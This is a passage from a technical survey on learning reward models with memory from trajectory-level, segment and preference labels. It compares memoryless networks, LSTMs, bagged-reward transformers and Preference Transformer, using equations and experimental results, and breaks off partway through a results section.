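$$r'_t=r_t+\varphi(h_{t+1})-\varphi(h_t).$$

Adding up the new rewards cancels the intermediate values of $\varphi$, so the total changes by $\varphi(h_T)-\varphi(h_0)$. If $\varphi$ is zero at the start and end of every labelled trajectory, the new rewards fit the labels exactly as well as the true ones. Moving the reward from the value to the press in A corresponds to a $\varphi$ of 0, then 5, then 0.

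More varied data can rule out some of these alternatives. When the value after a press varies, a model that reads forwards can assign only the average value to the press, with a correction at the next step. A labelled trajectory that stops right after the press would rule this out too, because its return is 0 and so the press must earn 0. Labels on short trajectories are therefore especially useful for locating the reward.

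When every trajectory has the same length, this kind of evidence is missing. If all trajectories last 100 steps, a hidden state that counts steps allows a $\varphi$ that rises and falls during the episode and returns to zero at step 100. A sufficiently flexible recurrent model can then fit any number of labels perfectly with wrong step rewards. The design of the network tends to favour the true rewards but does not guarantee them. An instance-space model uses the same head at every step, and a rule such as "no reward outside the treasure zone" is simpler to represent than a pattern of gains and losses that cancels exactly at the end.

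The embedding-space LSTM lacks even this tendency, because its training loss does not involve the partial predictions. Let $e_t$ be the error in the predicted total after step $t$. The error in the return is the last of these, $e_{T-1}$, while the error in the reward for step $t$ is $e_t-e_{t-1}$. Suppose one partial prediction in the middle of an episode is 10 too high and all the others are right. The return is then right, but one reward is 10 too high and the next is 10 too low. The prefix loss in *RUDDER* discourages such errors, although the reward can still fall on the press.

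### Results on the toy problems

Early and colleagues first tested the four networks on three problems: the toggle switch, which needs no memory; the push switch; and the dial, whose position multiplies each value. Here and in the larger tasks below, the oracle that labelled the trajectories also gives the true reward for each step. The networks are not trained on these rewards, but their predicted step rewards can be checked against them. For each problem, Early and colleagues used 80% of the trajectories for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 10% for testing. They based the stopping decision only on the error on returns, so nothing in the procedure selected for good step rewards.

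These are the mean squared errors on the test trajectories, averaged over ten repeats:

| Model | Toggle, return | Push, return | Dial, return | Toggle, reward | Push, reward | Dial, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | 0.030 | 3.337 | 5.489 | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.954 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 0.008 | 0.663 | 0.434 | 0.003 | 0.206 | 0.244 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 0.062 | 0.262 | 0.111 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
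| With skip connection | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.121 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.022 |

On the push switch and the dial, both instance-space LSTMs predict returns and rewards more accurately than the embedding-space LSTM, and their reward errors are about a tenth as large. On the dial, the plain instance-space LSTM is slightly better on returns and the one with the skip connection is slightly better on rewards, but these gaps are smaller than the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each average.

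The embedding-space LSTM's squared error on push-switch returns is a fifth of the memoryless network's, but its step rewards are worse. If the switch is on about half of the time, the memoryless network's best prediction for each reward is about half of the value, which is never wrong by more than half of the value. The switch often stays in one position for several steps, so these errors add up to a large error on the return. The embedding-space LSTM makes large errors on individual steps, but they cancel in the total. This one problem is weak evidence, since the LSTM's reward error of 0.206 has a standard error of 0.100, but the same pattern is much clearer in the larger tasks.

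The toy networks are tiny, with two extracted features, a hidden state of two numbers, and a single linear layer as the head. A linear layer can add the value to the switch position but cannot multiply them, so on the push switch the LSTM's gates have to do the multiplication. This makes the low errors of the instance-space models more impressive, and may help explain why they are not zero.

### Five tasks with hidden information

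The main experiments use five reinforcement-learning tasks. In four of them, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and earns rewards in a treasure zone, and the reward models receive only the agent's position at each step. The fifth is a modified version of the standard Lunar Lander problem, in which the agent controls the engines of a landing craft for up to 500 steps.

| Task | Reward | What the model has to remember |
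|---|---|---|
| Timer | −1 per step in the treasure zone up to step 50, then +1 | The time |
| Moving | +1 per step in a treasure zone that slides left and right | The zone's position and direction, which follow from the time |
| Key | +1 per step in the treasure zone, but only after a visit to a key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | The current charge, from 0 to 1, per step in the treasure zone | The charge, which grows by 0.02 per step in a charging zone |
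| Lunar Lander | Rewards for resting on the landing pad, then, after 50 steps there, for taking off and hovering | The number of steps on the pad |

For the four navigation tasks, Early and colleagues generated trajectories from random actions and discarded any that were too similar to those already kept, until they had 5,000 per task. For Timer, they kept at most ten trajectories for each combination of the number of steps in the treasure zone before and after the switch at step 50. This filter requires knowing what determines the reward, so someone who collects labels from people because the reward is unknown could not use it and might end up with a less informative set. For Lunar Lander, random actions rarely lead to a landing, so the 9,762 trajectories came from agents during training on the true reward.

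The mean squared errors on returns were:

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| With skip connection | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |

The mean squared errors on step rewards, with those for Lunar Lander in units of $10^{-5}$, were:

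| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| With skip connection | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

The Lunar Lander figures use returns and rewards divided by 100. They average only the best five of ten training runs because many of the others got stuck.

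Memory matters for predicting returns. The memoryless network has the largest return error on every task. On Timer, where returns can range from about −50 to 50, its typical error (root mean squared error) is about 11 points, compared with 0.8 for the skip-connection model.

The embedding-space LSTM can predict returns well while predicting individual rewards badly. On Timer, its typical error is only 1.8 points for returns but about 10 for a single reward, even though every true reward is −1, 0 or 1. Predicting 0 at every step would give a mean squared error of at most 1, compared with 101.8 for this model. A few very bad runs probably account for much of that average, as its standard error is 60. On Moving, the reward error of 3.033 has a standard error of only 0.715, and predicting 0 everywhere would again do better. The fixed episode length of 100 steps probably contributes to these failures,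 because the head trains only on hidden states from the end of an episode but then has to predict partial totals at all the earlier steps. Its reward errors are much smaller in the toy problems, where episode lengths vary between 10 and 20 steps.

On Key, the embedding-space LSTM has the lowest return error, 0.360 against 0.391 for the skip-connection model, but its reward error is ten times as high, 0.010 against 0.001. The difference in return error is smaller than the standard errors, so the two models are best treated as tied on returns. In practice, someone with human labels could compute only the return error, on held-out trajectories, and would therefore have no reason to avoid the model with the less accurate reward predictions.

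Adding up rewards during training is not enough by itself to learn accurate step rewards, either. On Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander, the plain instance-space LSTM predicts returns much better than the memoryless network but step rewards no better. The skip connection reduces the reward error to well below the memoryless network's on Timer and Moving, which fits the explanation that two numbers are too few to hold both the history and the agent's position. It also improves results on Key and Charger, where the plain version already does well.

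Lunar Lander, the hardest task, is the exception, with no sign that memory reduced the average error in step rewards. The skip-connection model's error is 7.365 and the memoryless network's is 7.484, with standard errors of about 1. Agents trained on the skip-connection model's rewards nevertheless learned to land, take off and hover. The average error can be a poor guide to how well rewards train an agent, because a model that rewards hovering only after a landing gives the right incentive even if the size of the reward is somewhat off.

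### Accuracy on the whole against accuracy on the parts

MIL researchers have long suspected that predicting instances first makes bag predictions worse. The usual reason, given by Ilse and colleagues, is that the true instance labels are unknown, so the instance predictor may be poorly trained and add errors to the bag prediction. The embedding-space LSTM's lower return errors on Key and Lunar Lander seem to fit this explanation. Early and colleagues attribute them to the model not having to express the return as a sum of rewards. But the skip-connection model has the lowest return error on the other three tasks, so any loss of accuracy from predicting instances first is small here compared with the benefit of a better architecture.

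A more recent test supports the same conclusion. In *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025) built artificial bags of 15 to 45 instances for which they could calculate the best achievable accuracy. In a positive bag, three neighbouring instances have a raised value in one of their 768 features, and any one of these raised values alone could be a chance fluctuation. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one. With 10,000 training bags, methods that treat instances separately scored at least 0.04 below the best achievable score, and the trend did not suggest that more data would close the gap. The most accurate method shares information between neighbouring instances, and the version that predicts a score for each instance before combining them came within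 0.014 of the best achievable score.

Context matters in these bags, as it does in trajectories, but the useful context is always in adjacent instances. A press of the switch can affect a reward 90 steps later, which sharing between neighbours would not capture, and the comparison did not include an LSTM. Harvey and colleagues also set a transformer's weights by hand and came close to the best achievable score, but training the same architecture fell at least 0.03 short. Any model with memory could have the same problem. A single GRU unit with hand-set weights can solve the push switch, but that does not ensure that training will find the solution.

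Memoryless models that predict and add remain in use where the current step contains everything relevant. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, learn a safety cost between 0 and 1 for each state and action, and add up the costs over a trajectory, with later steps counting slightly less. They have a few trajectories known to be unsafe and many unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. Their bags are groups of $K$ whole trajectories, not the steps of one trajectory. Training pushes the average total cost of an unsafe group above that of an unlabelled group. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, a random group contains at least one safe trajectory with probability

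$$1-(1-\alpha)^K,$$

which is about 97% for $\alpha=0.3$ and $K=10$. The comparison therefore usually points in the right direction even though nobody has sorted the unlabelled data.

A policy that imitates the low-cost trajectories was 3.7 times better on safety than the best competing method, by the median over all test environments, without earning less reward. Those environments include speed limits for simulated walking and swimming robots. A speed violation can be detected from a single step, so a cost without memory is reasonable. It would not work for a rule such as "do not enter the clean room after the dirty one", because the same step into the clean room is safe in one trajectory and unsafe in another.

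## Labels on segments and comparisons between segments

Raters who cannot supply the exact returns used so far may still give a thumbs up, a rating or a choice between two clips, and they may watch only part of an episode. A recurrent reward model can learn from all of these labels because it produces a total reward for any stretch of steps it reads. Only the loss, which compares that total with the label, has to change. Labels on part of an episode also raise the new problem of which hidden state the model should start from.

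### A loss for each kind of label

Let $\hat G(\xi)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over a labelled trajectory $\xi$, which may be a whole episode or a segment. If the label is a return, the loss is the squared error used so far. If a rater gives a total $G_j$ for each of $m$ segments, the loss adds up their squared errors:

$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(G_j-\hat G(\xi_j)\big)^2.$$

A success flag $y$ is 1 or 0, so the model has to turn its total into a probability. It can do this with the function $\sigma$ from the LSTM's gates and a learned threshold $b$:

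$$p=\sigma\big(\hat G(\xi)-b\big),\qquad L=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

With a threshold of 2.5, push-switch trajectory A (return 5) has a 92% chance of a success flag, and trajectory B (return 0) has an 8% chance.

A rating from 0 to $K-1$ needs $K-1$ thresholds, $b_1 < \dots < b_{K-1}$. The probability of a rating of at least $k$ is $\sigma(\hat G(\xi)-b_k)$, and the loss is $-\log P(y)$, where $y$ is the rating the person gave. With three possible ratings and thresholds at 1 and 4, $\hat G(\xi)=5$ gives probabilities of 2%, 25% and 73% for ratings 0, 1 and 2. Treating the rating as a return and using the squared error is simpler, but it assumes that neighbouring ratings are equally far apart.

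For a choice between two trajectories, the usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one beats the other. Here the scores are the summed recurrent rewards:

$$P(\xi^1\succ\xi^2)=\frac{\exp\hat G(\xi^1)}{\exp\hat G(\xi^1)+\exp\hat G(\xi^2)}=\sigma\big(\hat G(\xi^1)-\hat G(\xi^2)\big).$$

The loss is $-\log P$ of the rater's choice. A recurrent model that predicts 5 for A and 0 for B gives A a 99.3% chance of being chosen, with a loss of 0.007. A memoryless model predicts the same total for both, so its probability stays at 50% and its loss at 0.693, whatever its weights are.

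In all these cases, as with returns, the error pushes the reward of every step in a segment equally hard. A comparison pushes the rewards of steps in the chosen segment up and those in the other segment down by the same amount. A comparison therefore gives no more information than a return about which step in a segment deserves the credit.

Comparisons between segments of equal length also don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Adding 1 to every step's reward changes none of these comparisons, but it can change what an agent learns. If episodes can end early, the extra reward gives the agent a reason to stay in the episode for as long as possible. Comparing segments of different lengths can determine the level if raters judge segments by total reward rather than average reward.

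### How finely to cut an episode

Asking for more labels per episode takes more of the rater's time, and how much it helps depends on the kind of label. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides episodes of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and gives each segment either a thumbs up or down, or a noisy total of its rewards. It measures regret, which is the total reward an agent loses over many episodes by not yet following the best policy.

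With thumbs up or down, their bound on the regret contains the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\Big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a step reward. For 100 steps and a maximum of 0.5, the factor is about 70 billion for one segment, 148 for five and 3.5 for twenty. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size in the worst case. Their proof uses a task in which good and slightly worse behaviour both earn close to the maximum. Almost every long segment then gets a thumbs up, so the labels barely distinguish the two. In shorter segments the totals are smaller and the labels more varied.

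When the labels are totals, the number of segments hardly matters. More segments give more observations, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel when estimating an episode's return. Simulations of 100-step episodes split into 1 to 100 segments matched both results. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the same contrast to large state spaces where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For thumbs-up-or-down labels, it also allows segments of unequal length, though equal segments give the best bound.

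Someone who can collect reliable totals could therefore label whole episodes, but should cut the episodes into short segments if the labels are thumbs up or down. Both papers assume memoryless rewards, however, and regret measures only the agent's performance, which can be good even when the learned step rewards are inaccurate. For a recurrent model, totals for short segments also help show which step earned the reward.

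Du and colleagues use the success flags to infer rewards and then maximise the expected return. Maximising the chance of a thumbs up can lead to a different choice. With a threshold of 0, a guaranteed total of 1 has a 73.1% chance of a thumbs up. An even gamble between 0 and 3 has a higher average total, 1.5, but a slightly lower chance of a thumbs up, 72.6%. The best policy for getting a thumbs up may also depend on history, even if the rewards do not, because the benefit of another point depends on how many the agent already has.

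### Where the hidden state starts

Suppose someone cuts trajectory A just after the press, leaving a segment with the single step (0, 5). In the episode this step is worth 5 because the switch is on, but a model that starts every segment with the switch off predicts 0.

The simplest choice is to reset the hidden state to $h'_0$, the learned value used at the start of every episode. This works for whole episodes because no earlier steps are missing.

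The model can instead run from the start of the episode. For a segment that begins at step $i$ and lasts $n$ steps, it reads all the earlier steps to update the hidden state but counts only the rewards inside the segment:

$$\hat G=\sum_{t=i}^{i+n-1}R'(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta'(h_t,s_t,a_t)\ \text{ from } t=0.$$

The training error can then propagate back to a press outside the segment. This takes more computation, and the dataset has to include the steps before the segment.

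A third option is to learn a separate starting state for segments, but all segments then start from the same vector. If the switch is on half of the time, the best prediction for (0, 5) is 2.5, and the mean squared error is 6.25, the same as for the memoryless model on A and B. A longer segment does not help with the push switch, because if the switch's position is unknown before a press, it is still unknown afterward. A longer segment can help in the Key task, where a visit to the key zone during the segment determines whether the agent has the key.

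| Starting state | Prediction for (0, 5) if the switch is on | Prediction if it is off | Labels it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to the start of an episode | 0 | 0 | The rater saw only the clip and treats it as a new episode |
| Run from the start of the episode | 5 | 0 | The rater saw the whole episode |
| One learned state for all segments | 2.5 | 2.5 | The rater saw only the clip and makes some other fixed assumption |

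Whether to reset the recurrent model at the start of a segment depends on what the rater saw. A rater who watched only the clip cannot take into account a press that happened before it, so resetting is right. Running the model from the start of the episode would give it information the rater did not have. If the rater watched the whole episode and then scored one part of it, resetting is wrong. If the rater saw the clip with a few seconds of lead-in, the model should start at the beginning of the lead-in.

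An exception arises if the hidden state stands for something in the environment that people can see but the recorded state leaves out, a possibility that Early and colleagues point out. If the switch has a lamp, a rater who sees only the clip will still know that the value counts. The model does not receive the lamp as an input, so it has to run from the start of the episode to work out the switch position.

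A wrong starting state is hard to notice in comparison data. Suppose raters who watched whole episodes compare the segments (0, 5) and (0, 3). When only one segment's switch was on, they choose that segment. If the model's state is reset before each segment, the model receives identical inputs with opposite labels, and the disagreement looks like human error. Label collectors should therefore record where each rater started watching.

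### Training on short clips and running on long episodes

A model trained on clips of 20 steps may later have to score episodes of 1,000 steps or more, and small errors in its memory can build up. The GRU unit with hand-set weights described earlier lets in about 0.005% of its candidate state at each step without a press. Over 20 steps, this moves the "off" state from 0 to less than 0.001, too little to affect any label. After 10,000 steps without a press, "off" has risen to about 0.33 and "on" has fallen from 0.96 to about 0.72. A value of 5 would then give a reward of about 1.7 with the switch off.

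When an LSTM counts presses, as the simplified one in *RUDDER* does, its output layers learn from counts of up to 20 and may behave unpredictably when the counts reach several hundred.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes a general explanation for such failures, based on recurrent language models. These models fail on long sequences when training has covered only some of the hidden states they can reach. The most effective remedies start training sequences from states the model reached on earlier text instead of a fixed starting state. After 100 training steps of this kind, all the tested models could handle sequences of about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words).

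In a reward model, this remedy can go wrong if the hidden state is taken from another episode. That state might have the switch on when it was really off, and the model would then learn the wrong reward from the label. Running each segment from the start of its own episode avoids this and also exposes the network to late states. However, if the raters saw only isolated clips, it gives the model information that they did not have. In that case, it may be safer to collect some labels on long episodes, or at least to check how the hidden state behaves on them before training a policy.

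### Rewards for bags of steps

The most extensive experiments with segment totals come from Tang and colleagues, who published *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* in April 2025. Their decision process has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, but the reward function $R(B)$ applies to a bag $B$ of consecutive steps. The environment determines where each bag begins and ends. The agent maximises the expected sum of the bagged rewards:

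$$J_B(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{B}R(B)\Big].$$

When each bag contains one step, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. When one bag covers the whole episode, the episode has a single return. A bag's reward, $R(B)$, does not have to be the sum of its step rewards.

Their main theorem links this process to an ordinary one. If redistributed rewards $\hat r$ add up to $R(B)$ in every bag, both processes have the same optimal policies. The proof regroups a sum:

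$$\sum_B R(B)=\sum_B\sum_{t\in B}\hat r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

This is the return equivalence of *RUDDER* applied to bags, so a better split within each bag can only speed up learning.

In the theorem, $\hat r$ is a function of the current state and action. No such function exists if trajectories A and B of the push switch are bags. The redistributed reward must then depend on context, and the new process is Markovian only if its state includes the switch position.

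Tang and colleagues use a transformer, with a final layer that can also look ahead within a bag, to predict the step rewards. The training loss for each bag is the squared error on its total, plus a weighted error for predicting the next state:

$$L=\Big(\sum_{t\in B}\hat r_t-R(B)\Big)^2+\beta\sum_{t}\lVert\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

After each new episode, the method updates the reward model, recalculates the rewards for stored steps, and trains the policy on these steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

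The experiments used ten simulated control tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Four tasks (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) come from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The other six come from the DeepMind Control Suite and include swinging up a pole and catching a ball in a cup. Bags had 5, 25, 50, 100, 200 or 500 steps or covered the whole episode, and each agent trained for a million steps.

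The comparison included six other methods. Plain SAC received the bagged reward at the last step of each bag. IRCR splits rewards uniformly, and RRD trains a reward model with a randomised loss. HC, from *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021), changes the agent's value function to take sequences as input. Shaping and LIRPG are methods for sparse rewards. The comparison left out *RUDDER*, on the grounds that earlier studies had found that some of these methods performed better. It also included no recurrent reward model like those of Early and colleagues.

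With fixed bag lengths, plain SAC did worse as bags grew and HC did well only with short ones. The transformer had the best scores at all lengths, and with short bags it came close to an agent that receives the true reward at every step. A further test used bags of mixed lengths, with these average scores over three runs:

| Task | Bag length | SAC | IRCR | RRD | HC | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
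| Ant | 25–200 | 3 | 269 | 2,662 | 20 | 5,360 |
| Ant | 100–500 | −115 | 215 | 2,601 | −1 | 4,898 |
| Hopper | 25–200 | 287 | 3,275 | 2,509 | 474 | 3,433 |
| Hopper | 100–500 | 360 | 3,016 | 3,090 | 652 | 3,448 |
| HalfCheetah | 25–200 | 6 | 10,480 | 10,383 | 3,982 | 11,074 |
| HalfCheetah | 100–500 | −116 | 5,944 | 8,591 | 4,564 | 10,881 |
| Walker2d | 25–200 | 222 | 3,840 | 3,999 | 348 | 5,198 |
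| Walker2d | 100–500 | 251 | 3,398 | 4,221 | 497 | 4,979 |

Longer bags lowered the transformer's score by at most 9%, on Ant, while they lowered the uniform split's score by 43% on HalfCheetah. RRD, however, scored higher with longer bags on Hopper and Walker2d. With shorter bags on Hopper, the uniform split comes within 5% of the transformer's score, probably because part of the true reward there is a constant for staying upright. The uniform split trains in about 1 hour, compared with 22 for the transformer, which spends most of that time recalculating old rewards.

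Another test allowed bags to overlap or leave gaps. The theorem does not cover this case because its proof counts every step exactly once. With bags of 100 to 200 steps and gaps or overlaps of up to 40 steps, the transformer scored 5,202 on Walker2d, compared with 4,179 for IRCR and 331 for RRD.

The error on the bagged rewards also grew with bag length. On Ant, the squared error summed over an episode rose from 0.078 with bags of 5 steps to 0.769 with bags of 100 and 6.195 with the whole episode as one bag. Most of this increase arises because step errors are added up within each bag before being squared. If every predicted step reward is too high by $e$, 100 steps in bags of 5 give a squared error of $20\times(5e)^2=500e^2$, while bags of 50 give $2\times(50e)^2=5{,}000e^2$. When divided by the square of the bag length, the error per bag was no higher for long bags than for short ones.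 These errors measure only bag totals, and the only evidence on individual steps is a plot of one Hopper episode with bags of 100 steps, where the predicted rewards rose and fell with the true ones.

The main tests also provide little evidence about memory, because each bagged reward was a sum of the simulator's ordinary step rewards. An appendix reports tests of three other rules. The first sums the squared step rewards, keeping their signs, which is still a memoryless sum. The second squares the total, so a step reward of 3 adds 9 to an empty bag but 27 to a bag that already contains 1 and 2. The third gives most weight to the highest rewards in the bag. The transformer beat most of the other methods under all three rules, although its scores fell somewhat with longer bags when the rule squared the total.

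### Bags in advertising and mobile health

Automated bidding for online advertisements uses bags for a different reason. Each step's reward is known but very noisy, because even a good bid rarely leads to a sale or other conversion. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *EBaReT*, group 8 consecutive steps into a bag and redistribute its total according to how closely each action resembles an expert's:

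$$\hat r_t=\frac{\exp(d_t/\beta)}{\sum_{j\in B}\exp(d_j/\beta)}\sum_{j\in B}r_j.$$

The score $d_t$ comes from a separate network that learns to recognise expert bids. With the paper's setting of $\beta=0.5$, an action whose score is 0.5 higher than another's receives 2.7 times as much reward. The formula preserves each bag's total exactly, unlike a model that only learns to match it. But it assumes that expert-like actions deserve the credit, and it cannot assign a negative reward in a bag with a positive total.

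Redistribution improved results in five of seven test periods, though by only 0.01 in one of them, and raised the average from 35.6 to 36.5 conversions. In a one-week live test at the video company Kuaishou, the full system produced 13% more conversions than a baseline on the same budget. That test does not isolate the effect of the bags, because the system also used expert data in training and when choosing bids.

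Splitting a bag's reward among its actions makes less sense when the actions work jointly. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studies HeartSteps, a mobile-health programme that decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. The reward is the user's commitment to being active, measured once a day by a survey. A suggestion can lead to more walking in the next half hour, but frequent notifications make people lose interest in the app. The value of the fifth suggestion therefore depends on the previous four.

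Gao and colleagues add the relevant history to the agent's state, using a causal graph drawn by experts. They do not estimate step rewards or assume that the daily reward is a sum. The state contains the previous day's reward and app use, the suggestions already sent that day and the steps walked after each, and the user's recent activity. The agent learns a separate value for each of the five daily decisions and receives the reward after the last one. This is like giving an agent the position of the push switch as an extra variable, and it requires someone to know in advance which history matters.

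They tested the method on simulated users based on data from 42 real ones, over 252 days. It earned more reward than the alternatives in six of seven versions of the simulation, including three that broke assumptions in the experts' graph. The exception was a version in which each suggestion had strong benefits and sending one almost every time was close to optimal. One alternative chose all five actions at the start of the day, so it could not respond to how much the user walked later that day.

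## Transformers compared with recurrent reward models

The bagged-reward experiments used a transformer instead of a recurrent network. An LSTM compresses all earlier steps into a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer attends to the steps themselves each time it computes a reward.

### Rereading the past

The rereading operation is called attention. For every step $j$, the network computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and for the current step $t$ it also computes a query $q_t$. All three are learned functions of the step's features and its position in the sequence. The output for step $t$ is a weighted average of the values:

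$$z_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}v_j,\qquad a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key. A step gets a large weight when its key matches the query.

Attention works well for a task like Key, where a single visit to the key zone makes the treasure count. Suppose $q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ is 10 for a step in the key zone and 0 for any other. One visit among 100 steps then gets 99.6% of the attention weight, whether it happened 2 steps ago or 90. During training, the error also reaches that visit directly instead of passing back through 90 hidden states.

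The push switch is harder for a transformer because its position depends on whether the number of presses so far is odd. The simplest attention pattern gives every step equal weight and outputs the fraction of steps with a press. One more press changes that fraction by $1/t$, which is 0.1 at step 10 and 0.01 at step 100, and later layers have to convert the fraction into "odd" or "even". A GRU can track the position with a single unit that flips its state at each press.

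Most transformer reward models compute each reward from a window of the last $H$ steps, so earlier steps cannot affect it. With $H=100$, for example, the reward cannot reflect whether a press 150 steps ago left the switch on. But these models never process a sequence longer than their training clips, so they avoid the slow build-up of memory errors that can affect a recurrent model on long episodes.

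### Causal and two-way attention

The sum above includes only steps up to $t$. This is causal attention, and it lets the model produce a reward as soon as a step happens, as an LSTM can. With two-way attention, the output for step 10 of a 100-step segment can depend on step 90, so the model cannot give step 10 its final reward until the segment ends. This delay matters less for recorded data, where the later steps are already available, than for an agent that needs rewards while it acts.

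In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward for a step during training depends on the state, the action and a compressed description of the next $k$ steps, computed with attention over only the current and later steps. After training, the method scores a step without its actual future by sampling several likely futures, given the current state and action, and averaging the rewards.

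In a small test, one action led to a bad state 90% of the time. Over 500 training runs, both this method and an ordinary memoryless model predicted every preference label correctly, but the memoryless model overestimated the reward for the risky action in almost half of the runs. But this method's averaged reward depends only on the current state and action, so it could not solve the push switch either.

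### Memory and cost per step

The following costs are approximate, for networks that use vectors of $d$ numbers. $T$ is the length of a training segment.

| Architecture | Kept between steps | Work for one new step | Work for a training segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM or GRU | One or two vectors | $d^2$ | $Td^2$, one step after another |
| Transformer that stores past keys and values | $2td$ numbers per layer | $d^2+td$ | $Td^2+T^2d$, all steps in parallel |
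| Transformer that recomputes a window | The last $H$ steps | $Hd^2+H^2d$ | $Td^2+T^2d$, all steps in parallel |
| State-space model with $N$ numbers per channel | $Nd$ numbers | $d^2+Nd$ | $T(d^2+Nd)$, in parallel |

Storing keys and values saves a transformer work only while the sequence grows at one end. When a window slides, the oldest step drops out, and if the model numbers positions within the window, every remaining step gets a new position and the model has to recompute it. An LSTM scores an episode of 1,000 steps in 1,000 updates. A transformer that treats each state and each action as a separate input, and rereads the latest 100 steps at every step, processes about 190,000 inputs. A graphics processor can handle many windows at once, so the gap in running time is smaller than the gap between these counts. The extra computation is modest when a fixed dataset needs scoring only once,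 but it adds up when the reward model keeps changing and the method has to rescore old steps.

State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network that tries to combine cheap steps with parallel training. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which uses one such model for an agent's policy, gives the basic equations for each channel:

$$h_k=Ah_{k-1}+Bx_k,\qquad y_k=Ch_k.$$

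Computation grows only linearly with sequence length. With constant $A$ and $B$, this update can count presses of the switch, but it cannot flip a stored bit on a press and leave it unchanged otherwise. Later layers would have to compute whether the count is odd, as in a transformer.

Efficient memory is useful only if the network learns to use it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a GRU, a transformer and the state-space model S4 as the memory of an agent with incomplete observations, giving each a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. The GRU performed best in every case. Training collapsed when the other architectures replaced it in both halves of the system at once. These results are for agents rather than reward models. Fixing the size of the state also favours networks that compress well, whereas a transformer's usual advantage is that it doesn't have to compress.

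### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, designed a reward model for comparisons between segments, with two kinds of attention:

1. The model turns each state and each action into a separate vector, so a segment of $H$ steps gives $2H$ inputs.
2. A causal layer produces a vector $x_t$ for each step from the inputs up to that step.
3. A "preference attention layer" turns each $x_t$ into a query, a key and a single number $r_t$, which is the reward for the step.
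4. Two-way attention over the whole segment gives each reward an importance weight $w_t$.

The weight of a step is the average attention that it receives from all steps, and the segment's score is the weighted sum of the rewards:

$$w_t=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)},\qquad \text{score}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t r_t.$$

This score replaces the plain sum of rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. The weights add up to 1, as in attention pooling, so the score is a weighted average. The idea is that people judge a clip mainly by a few remarkable moments. In the examples that Kim and colleagues plotted, the weights rose sharply when a simulated robot turned towards its goal or flipped over.

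Policy training does not use the weights, because $w_t$ depends on later steps. The model reads the last $H$ steps, and the agent receives the unweighted $r_t$ for the newest one. The agent therefore maximises something different from what the model fitted to the labels. Suppose segment X has rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 0 with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while segment Y has four rewards of 5 with equal weights. The scores are 7 and 5, so the model gives X an 88% chance of being preferred. The unweighted totals are 10 and 20, so an agent trained on these rewards would favour Y.

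The weights are also unnecessary in principle. Any label on a segment equals the sum of the changes in a running score, as in the peak-end example, and a causal model with memory can output those changes as its rewards. An LSTM that sums its rewards can represent the same labels, and policy training can use the same totals. Weights may still make the right answer easier to learn from a few hundred comparisons.

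### Results with human and scripted labels

Kim and colleagues compared their model with a memoryless network and with the skip-connection LSTM of Early and colleagues, which they reimplemented with a larger hidden state. To produce the labels, they judged 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips per dataset themselves. Each clip had 100 steps and lasted about three seconds. They then trained memoryless policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recorded steps.

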